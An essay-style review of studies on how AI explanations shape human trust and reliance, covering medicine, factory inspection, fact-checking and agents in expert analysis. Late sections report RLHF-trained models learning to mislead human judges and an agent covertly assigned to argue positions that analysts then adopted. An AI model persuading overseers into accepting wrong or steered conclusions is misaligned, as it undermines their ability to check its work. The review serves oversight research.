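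The result was quite different with written logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 new participants an AI that was again right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answers and 47.0 percent for those who saw probabilities. The explanation group also had the highest recovery rate, 47.5 percent. The probabilities helped little because the model usually gave its answer a very high probability, whether or not it was right.

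Written explanations don't always help people answer written questions, though they are perhaps easier to check against a written question than against a grid of shapes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that when the AI was wrong, explanations made people do worse on LSAT questions and on a task about beer reviews.

The original abstract also includes the claim that ratings such as trust and clarity are poor predictors of performance. Yet on the puzzles, people shown probabilities were the most accurate group and gave the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. The same was true of people shown the AI's explanations on the logic questions. In these two studies, choosing the best-rated display would have meant choosing the one whose users were most accurate.

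### Accepting wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates on Prolific. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

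There were 25 people in each of five groups. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
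| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell the difference.

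The paper reports no significance tests. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so chance alone would often produce differences of about seven points. The 58.0 percent for one-sided arguments is therefore no real evidence that they make people accept more errors. The 46.9 percent for arguments on both sides is promising, and the test should be repeated with more people.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the question, might solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. The next table shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50 percent.

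| False trust | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of that text | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

Knowing the answer made more difference than any explanation. One-sided arguments barely helped people who couldn't solve the question, who are the most likely to need help. Arguments on both sides worked best for people who had some idea of the answer, and the full reasoning text worked best for people who had none. These groups are even smaller, so the exact order means little.

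### Changing one's mind

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured reliance by having people answer once before seeing an AI's suggestion and again afterwards. Their 283 Prolific participants read about 15 university students in Portugal and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Some got no explanation of the AI's suggestion, while others saw which facts had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text.

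Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time alone and 72.3 percent of the time with the AI, which was right in 73 percent of cases. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong.

People with experience of AI wrongly switched in 32.3 percent of cases, compared with 40.2 percent for people without it. They also switched less often when the AI was right, in 47.1 percent of cases compared with 51.0 percent. So they were partly better at spotting errors and partly harder to persuade. Participants reported their own experience, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups.

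When given written explanations, people without AI experience switched to the AI's answer 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. This is close to the effect of the persuasive explanation in the invented example, except that the measure here is reliance, not confidence. People with AI experience did better with the same explanations, switching 51.1 percent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 percent when it was wrong. But bar charts misled them 59.0 percent of the time, so experience didn't protect them in general.

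Spillner and colleagues write that the texts made people 6.5 times as likely to switch, but this is a ratio of odds. In their statistical model, it corresponds to a rise in the chance of switching from about 36 to 79 percent for a typical person without AI experience, roughly double. More importantly, the difference may not all come from the explanations. The groups with no explanation and with highlights took part in an earlier round, in which the team had scripted the AI's suggestions, while the groups with texts and bar charts took part later and saw suggestions from a real model.

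Many participants hardly read the explanations. The team hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87 percent of participants missed it. That case was easy and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This is worrying for oversight, because if the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, the overseer is unlikely to read the explanation that might reveal it.

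### Explanations that left confidence alone

The best evidence on the other side comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 Prolific participants eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

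One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and how certain the AI was. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.70 with explanations of the verdict and 5.78 in each of the other two groups. The study found no effect on confidence (p = .652). That result alone wouldn't rule out a large effect, but the averages are so close that one is unlikely.

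The explanations didn't significantly change trust or reliance either. Participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5 percent of the time when it explained the verdict, 32.1 percent when it explained its certainty and 35.5 percent in the control group. The explanations might have a small effect in either direction, but there is no sign here of the near-total persuasion that Spillner and colleagues saw in some participants.

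The documents probably accounted for much of the difference. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People who can check a verdict against its sources don't have to rely on the explanation for confidence. Even so, people with explanations checked less. The control group opened all the evidence 83 percent of the time, compared with 55 and 57 percent for the other groups.

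Two features of the design may also have hidden an effect. The control group's sentence was a sort of placebo, so if the mere presence of an explanation raises confidence, it would have done so in all three groups. Participants also rated their confidence in a choice between using the verdict and doing more research, and being very sure that a claim needs more research is different from being very sure that it is false.

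*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of hospital staff rotas, also found that explanations had no significant effect on confidence. Participants welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. In both studies, explanations seem to have replaced some checking without making people more confident.

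### What a helpfulness rating measures

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated both kinds of explanation more helpful than the control sentence (averages of 3.80 and 3.88 versus 3.32 out of 5). They may have had good reasons, since a summary saves reading. But anyone who took "helpful" to mean that people made better decisions would have been wrong.

When participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated whether an AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached an answer, many were probably reporting whether the reasoning had convinced them. They gave this rating after deciding whether the answer was right. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, and their judgment was correct 55.8 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer only 35.6 percent of the time, and their judgment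 was correct 66.7 percent of the time.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding this 83.0 percent of the time, although a different model had written those arguments after the AI answered. They found the reasoning text that the AI had actually produced on the way to its answer helpful 56.5 percent of the time.

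*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes an experiment with 136 people in which ratings of satisfaction, trust and helpfulness were all negatively correlated with performance. When an explanation makes a good case for a wrong answer, the same person can rate it highly and make the wrong decision. The relationship isn't always negative, since higher ratings went with better performance in Cohen and colleagues' studies. But a researcher who has collected only ratings can't tell whether higher ratings went with better or worse performance.

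If asked "Was this helpful?", the radiologist in the invented example might judge by how much surer the explanation made them feel. The persuasive explanation made them 12 points surer of every diagnosis. The informative one made them 20 points less sure of the 30 diagnoses they got wrong, where it was most useful but probably felt least helpful.

A better test would use cases with known answers, including plenty where the AI is wrong. Each rater, whether a crowdworker or a fraud analyst, would give an answer and a percentage confidence before and after seeing the explanation. Another group would get a placebo explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read. The researchers would report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If they also want to ask raters how well they feel they understand the model, they should first have the raters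 predict its output on a few new cases.

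## Do the same explanations help experts and non-experts?

Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to find than radiologists. If an explanation improved both groups' decisions by about the same amount, researchers could test it on crowdworkers and save the radiologists' time. A few studies provide evidence on this, because they gave similar explanations to people with different levels of expertise and measured their decisions.

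### Circuit boards and lungs

The most direct comparison comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 factory workers inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, at about ten seconds per image. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas that looked different from a faultless board.

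The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards a worker rejects and the share of faultless boards they approve. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a worker who approved every board would be right 86 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent, and those who also saw the heat map had 96.3 percent, a gain of 7.7 points. The AI alone had 95.6 percent, so if workers had no heat map, the factory would have done better to use the AI without them.

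Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points. They describe this as slightly smaller than the factory workers' gain, but they don't report a test of the difference. The standard errors of the two gains were about 2.2 and 1.7 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2.2² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.8 points.

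The difference is only 1.4 points, and the data are compatible with the crowdworkers gaining anywhere from 7 points less than the factory workers to 4 points more. On the share of defects caught, the crowdworkers gained slightly more (11.3 points against 11.0).

This doesn't prove that the two groups benefit equally, because the range is wide. But a company that had tested the heat maps only on crowdworkers would have installed them, and that would have been the right decision for its own staff.

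In a second experiment, 113 radiologists used a different AI to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. They found 90.4 percent of the lesions with or without the maps, so the gain came entirely from healthy X-rays, where the share they correctly cleared rose from about 68 to 77 percent (calculated from the published figures).

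The two groups of experts responded differently to the AI's mistakes:

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

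In the factory, heat maps helped people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. In radiology, people who saw heat maps agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AIs' published accuracy implies that each made only five mistakes, so these figures depend on very few images, and Senoner and colleagues give no statistical test of the radiologists' drop from 57.7 to 50.8 percent. Still, the two settings might differ because the AI's mistakes are easier to see in the factory. If a heat map highlights part of a circuit board where nothing is missing or damaged, the worker can see that the AI is wrong, but even a radiologist may be unsure about a faint shadow in a lung.

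### Significant for one group but not the other

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often read chest X-rays at work but had much less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. On some of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all of it, including the arrows.

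In the six cases that the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = .120). Only the first gain is significant at the usual .05 threshold. Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-radiologists benefited considerably, which readers could easily take to mean that they benefited more than radiologists did.

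But each p-value compares one group's gain with zero, not with the other group's gain. Working back from the p-values gives approximate standard errors of 2.8 points for the non-radiologists and 2.2 for the radiologists. The gains differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the p-value for the difference is about .5. If the arrows helped both groups equally, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time.

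The proper way to test the difference is to include an interaction term in the statistical model that estimates how much the effect of seeing arrows depends on whether the physician is a radiologist. Gaube and colleagues included an interaction between the arrows and the supposed source of the advice, but none between the arrows and specialty, so they did not test whether the two groups benefited differently. They acknowledge that they recruited fewer physicians than planned and might have missed small effects, especially when comparing the two groups.

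Comparing significance levels between groups is a common mistake that can easily produce false differences. Suppose an explanation helps experts and non-experts by exactly the same amount, and a study has a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect in each group. Half of the time, the effect will be significant in one group and not in the other. Researchers who compare significance levels will then report that expertise matters, and each group is equally likely to be the one that seems to benefit.

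If the true difference between the specialties were 2.25 points, a study like this one would need more than 4,000 physicians, roughly twenty times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Which group benefits more can depend on whether the benefit is measured in percentage points or in the share of errors removed. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, radiologists were right 94.6 percent of the time and non-radiologists 86.8 percent. Gaube and colleagues point out that radiologists had less room to improve, and on the most difficult case the arrows seemed to help them substantially too. Suppose, with invented starting points, that the arrows took radiologists from 90 to 93.4 percent and non-radiologists from 80 to 85.7. Non-radiologists would gain more percentage points, but radiologists would eliminate a larger share of their errors, 34 percent compared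 with 28.

### Gaining from persuasion

All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' study was correct, and the researchers counted participants as accurate if they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, either fully or with a slight modification. So accuracy measured how often participants agreed with the advice. We can't tell from the study whether the arrows helped physicians see the problem on the X-ray or made the advice more convincing.

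This matters for comparing experts with non-experts, because persuasion alone would help non-experts more. In the earlier formula for the joint accuracy of a doctor and a model, h is the doctor's accuracy alone and m is the model's. If an explanation makes the doctor accept right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount d, their joint accuracy changes by

d × (m − h).

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model is right 85 percent of the time. A non-expert who is right 70 percent of the time alone gains 1.5 points of accuracy, while an expert who is right 95 percent of the time alone loses 1 point. A study would find that the explanation helped non-experts and harmed experts, even though it raised acceptance equally in both groups and helped neither tell right answers from wrong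 ones.

The advice in this study was always right, so m is 1. Persuading people to follow it therefore helps everyone, and it helps the least accurate people most. The larger gain among non-radiologists, if it is real, is what we would expect if the arrows only made people more likely to follow the advice.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI, with or without explanations. Nine studies found that AI assistance helped experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust the AI less, and in half of the relevant studies they followed its recommendations less often. Jackson and colleagues think this is broadly sensible, since people who are already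 accurate have the least to gain and the most to lose from accepting advice.

An explanation could therefore fail to help experts even though they respond to it exactly as crowdworkers do. Researchers can check for this by reporting how often each group accepted right and wrong outputs, as Senoner and colleagues did for the factory workers and radiologists. If the explanation widens the gap between the two rates among crowdworkers, there is some reason to hope that it will inform experts as well. If it raises both rates without widening the gap, the benefit will disappear once the users are as accurate as the model.

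### Birds and bad explanations

Explanations can also be wrong, and non-experts may be less able to notice. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 136 people, recruited mainly through birding and conservation groups and Prolific. A bird identification test separated them into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent.

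Each participant identified twelve birds from photographs, saw an AI's answer and an explanation for each, and answered again. The AI was wrong about six of the birds. Its explanations were wrong for half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers.

Some participants read a description, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly", which counted as wrong if it included a feature that the species named by the AI doesn't have. Others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that it treated as most similar. These counted as wrong if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

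"Wrong" here means that the explanation doesn't fit the AI's answer, which is different from being unfaithful. The AI once mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers classed this explanation as wrong, although it would have revealed the right answer to an expert who recognised the birds.

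Unlike Gaube and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues tested the interaction. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, a correct explanation had more effect on whether non-experts switched to the AI's answer than on whether experts did, both for descriptions (p = .05) and for photographs (p = .03). If the published coefficients are log-odds, as they appear to be, a correct set of photographs with neutral wording nearly tripled non-experts' odds of switching and barely changed experts' odds.

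These p-values are close to the threshold, and each participant saw only three birds of each type, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also tested whether expertise changed how explanations affected people's ability to stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong. They found no significant difference, but the estimates for the descriptions were so unstable that the test had little chance of detecting one.

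The results suggest that experts rely more on what they can see in the photograph and non-experts rely more on the explanation. If so, a test on non-experts will exaggerate both the value of good explanations to experts and the danger of bad ones.

Incorrect explanations can also make people less accurate, both while they use an AI and afterwards, when they work alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports this effect from an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and its written explanations. The risk is greater for a trainee who uses explanations to learn what pneumonia looks like than for a radiologist who already knows.

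### Two kinds of explanation

So far, the comparison has mostly been between having an explanation and not having one, but experts and non-experts might also benefit from different kinds of explanation. One chest X-ray experiment that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared local explanations, which are about the case at hand, with global ones, which describe how the model works in general. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious part of the patient's X-ray. The global one was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar.

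The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 from internal or emergency medicine. When the AI's advice was correct, they were right 92.8 percent of the time with boxes and 85.3 percent with typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6 percent of the time with boxes and 26.1 percent with typical X-rays, which was not a significant difference. Physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right, so some of the advantage of boxes may have come from persuasion.

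The benefit of boxes depended on both the physician's specialty and the AI's stated confidence. Given correct advice, non-radiologists did better with boxes when the AI was highly confident, and radiologists did better with boxes when it was less confident. This three-way interaction was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .04).

This is the clearest sign in these medical studies that specialty changes how people use an explanation, but it is hard to interpret. The boxes were more precise when the AI was confident, and the typical X-rays were more clear-cut, so physicians may have been responding to those differences instead of the stated confidence. Jackson and colleagues say the result shows that experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain and non-experts did not. That goes too far. Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so the result shows only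 which of two explanations worked better, not whether either was better than none.

The format of written explanations also affects radiologists' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news article about a 2026 experiment, reports that radiologists using a language model were most accurate when it explained its answer step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. Such lists are standard in medicine, so familiarity with the format evidently didn't prevent these errors.

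### Seventy-six dermatologists

Experts also differ among themselves. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 skin images, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. At first, the AI gave them only its diagnosis. In a later phase, they diagnosed the same images again, and the AI also named the features behind its diagnosis and marked where they were.

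The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 percent to 82.7 percent with the explanations (p = .013), but while 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The 20 dermatologists who scored lower with explanations may have done so by chance, not because the explanations harmed them. With 16 images, one more or one fewer correct diagnosis moves a score by 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half a diagnosis per dermatologist. People who read the same images twice will change a few answers even without explanations. If the explanations had no effect and every change in score was equally likely to be up or down, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would happen about 8 percent of the time. The average gain is better evidence than the number of dermatologists who improved or declined, because it includes how much each score changed.

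Even the average gain may not come entirely from the explanations. The phase with explanations always came second, so the dermatologists had already seen each image and had some practice with the task. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. A comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from the explanations.

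Dermatologists with more years of experience did not benefit noticeably more or less than others. Among the 61 in this analysis, the correlation between experience and improvement was −0.08 (p = .55). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.33 to 0.17, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

The team's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found the opposite, that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations. But it measured experience by how often dermatologists used a dermatoscope (a magnifying device for examining skin) and whether they did research with it, while the later study used years in the job. Someone can practise dermatology for twenty years and rarely use a dermatoscope. Clinicians in the earlier study also trusted the AI very slightly more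 when its reasons overlapped with their own, which fits the general tendency of experts to trust plausible explanations.

The eye-tracking study also gives an example of how to interpret a significant result alongside a non-significant one. The researchers tracked 51 of the dermatologists with webcams and 25 with a dedicated device. The first group improved by 3.2 points (p = .018) and the second by 2.3 points (p = .31). Chanda and colleagues suggested that the second group might have been too small for its improvement to reach significance, and didn't conclude that explanations helped only the webcam group.

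### Thirteen clinical studies

Explanations seemed fairly helpful to experts in these experiments, but the wider medical evidence is less encouraging. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

The five positive studies include Senoner and colleagues' experiments, Gaube and colleagues' study and the comparison of boxes with typical X-rays, so they are not new evidence. The X-ray comparison arguably shouldn't be counted among the five, because it had no group without explanations.

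Counting studies this way also repeats the error of comparing significance levels, because it treats a finding of no significant effect as a finding of no effect. Gaube and colleagues' study counts as an improvement, but if they had recruited only the radiologists and obtained the same 3.41-point gain, it would have counted as no effect. Some of the six studies counted as showing no effect may have been too small to detect one. A better summary would combine each study's effect size with its margin of error.

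The review does show that explanations can do harm. In three studies, they were more likely to lower clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its mistakes. A hospital can't assume that medical expertise will enable its doctors to recognize a bad explanation.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to a working hospital. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had scripted the AI's advice. Jackson and colleagues also excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers because they considered small studies weak evidence about differences between people, but many studies of specialists are small.

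Everyone in the review was a health professional, so a "non-expert" might be a trainee or a specialist in another field. The emergency physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study knew much more about medicine than a crowdworker does, including what pneumonia is and why missing it matters. Evidence that explanations help radiologists and emergency physicians similarly is therefore no reason to expect them to help crowdworkers in the same way.

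### When a crowd can stand in for experts

The factory experiment is the only one of these studies that directly compared crowdworkers with working experts and also included groups that saw no explanations. Its results probably carry over to similar tasks, so it matters what made the task suitable.

A heat map shows people where to look. Jackson and colleagues suggest that interpreting images depends more on visual search than other kinds of diagnosis do, which depend more on reasoning about possible causes. A crowdworker can follow a heat map to a spot on a circuit board as easily as a factory worker can. The crowdworker can also recognise a fault there, such as a missing component, because faultless boards of the same type look almost exactly alike.

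In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) found that being able to see a handwritten number is not always enough to judge whether an AI has read it correctly. They tested 96 Prolific participants, all native English speakers, on the familiar digits from 0 to 9 and on numerals in the script of Kannada, a language spoken in southern India. For each of the AI's answers, participants saw three similar examples from its training data. They also had a printed version of every numeral for reference.

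Excluding neutral answers, participants spotted 77 percent of the AI's errors on familiar digits but only 43 percent on Kannada digits, which means they accepted more than half of the wrong Kannada readings. The same people judged both scripts, so the difference can't be due to one group being brighter or more careful than the other.

These participants had everything they needed to see on the screen, but they didn't know how much a handwritten numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. English speakers know that a 2 can be written with or without a loop at the bottom, but they don't know which variations are acceptable in Kannada numerals. Radiologists have the equivalent knowledge about lungs, which vary between healthy people in ways that circuit boards don't.

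Ford and Keane's experiment shows that an explanation of this kind doesn't bring non-experts up to the level of people who know the subject, even though participants rated the examples for wrong Kannada readings 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples didn't help people identify errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't show this, because everyone saw the examples and some people might have done even worse without them.

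Results from crowdworkers are most likely to hold for experts when the explanation points to something visible that people can judge without special training. For example, crowdworkers might be suitable for testing whether a heat map helps people notice a missing component, a crack in a casing or a printed label in the corner of an X-ray. The size of the benefit may still differ, because experts may already be good at finding such things without help.

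The result may not apply to experts when the task requires knowing what is normal or having information that isn't in the image. Suppose the pneumonia model flags a patient because of a cloudy patch that is an old scar. A radiologist might recognise the scar, or look up last year's X-ray and find the same patch. A crowdworker can do neither, so an experiment with crowdworkers could show that the heat map leads people to accept the false alarm when it would have led a radiologist to check. The experiment could also miss harm to radiologists, if a persuasive heat map leads them to abandon a correct judgment that crowdworkers would never have made.

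## Can experts oversee AI that argues its own case?

Language models can argue for their conclusions, unlike a heat map, which only shows a radiologist where to look. Many now work as agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and then write an account of what they did and why.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent why its pneumonia model raises more false alarms on one ward than on the others. The agent delivers 300 lines of code, a dozen charts and a two-page report that blames the ward's old X-ray machine. The agent based the report on its own analysis, so if it misread a column of the data, the report will probably contain the same mistake. Its fluent prose may also make readers more confident in it, whether or not it is right. A radiologist can check one of the model's flags by looking at the X-ray for a minute, but checking the report could mean spending days redoing the analysis.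 An overseer without that time must judge the conclusion mostly by the agent's own argument.

Developers also train language models to give answers that people approve of. If those people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

Researchers studied this problem before agents were common. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), non-experts answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and their answers were compared with a key written by experts. They did better than the chatbot alone or people alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent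 without the debate, and did better than judges who heard one model argue for one side.

Wen and colleagues (2024) got a more worrying result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers people accepted by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

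All these questions had right answers, and Bowman's and Khan's teams deliberately chose non-experts. In autumn 2026, several studies tested working professionals instead, and one of them used decisions with no right answer.

### A coin flip for each decision

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts use an agent, it writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important choices. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

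The participants used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 percent of its members had signed up for a subsidised advice service. The board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, enough to justify offering it to every farm, but hadn't defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices that the participants faced:

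| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

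Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms changed after joining with how much other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the farms directly and corrects for known differences between them. A competent analyst could defend either method. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that each of the four analytical choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

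For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew or guessed any of this.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, when 50 percent would mean that the agent had no influence. The paper's main measure is how much more often they chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 points (p < .001), which is the same result in another form, since 86 − 14 = 72. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts and the agent can't have agreed this often just by recognising the same better option.

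Many analysts had no opinion to defend. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77 percent of decisions. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other. They were 53 percentage points less likely to switch when the agent agreed with them.

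### Whose reasons were they?

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 77 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison. The number of good reasons to use difference-in-differences is limited, and an analyst who chose it without the agent would probably give some of the same ones. The nearly verbatim passages are stronger evidence that the agent supplied the reasons. The 15 percent doesn't show that the others were hiding anything, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally discuss the method, not who suggested it. Still, someone who read only these explanations would rarely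 learn that the agent had influenced the analysis, and Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

Experts can be wrong about what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices shown to estate agents and undergraduates. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the agents mostly denied being influenced, whereas the students admitted it.

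### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). Each participant made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data on recommendations. The true direct effect could be zero or considerable.

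The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly. Suppose the service shows a gain of 5 percent in yield per hectare but only 1 percent in yield per unit of cost (invented numbers). An analyst who accepts the agent's case for using yield per hectare has good reason to recommend a rollout, even if the agent then argues for discontinuing the service. On their own, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones, but the result is consistent with how the task worked.

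The trial has other limits. The team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent had instructions to take a side, and every participant did the same task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have arrived with a firm view on whether to measure yield by land or by cost.

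### Why deference here is not an error

People can over-rely on an AI only when there is a right answer, and Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions without one. Yield per hectare is a sensible measure if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per unit of cost is if it is short of money. An analyst who doesn't know whether land or money is scarcer isn't making a mistake by accepting a reasonable suggestion, so the 86 percent is not an error rate.

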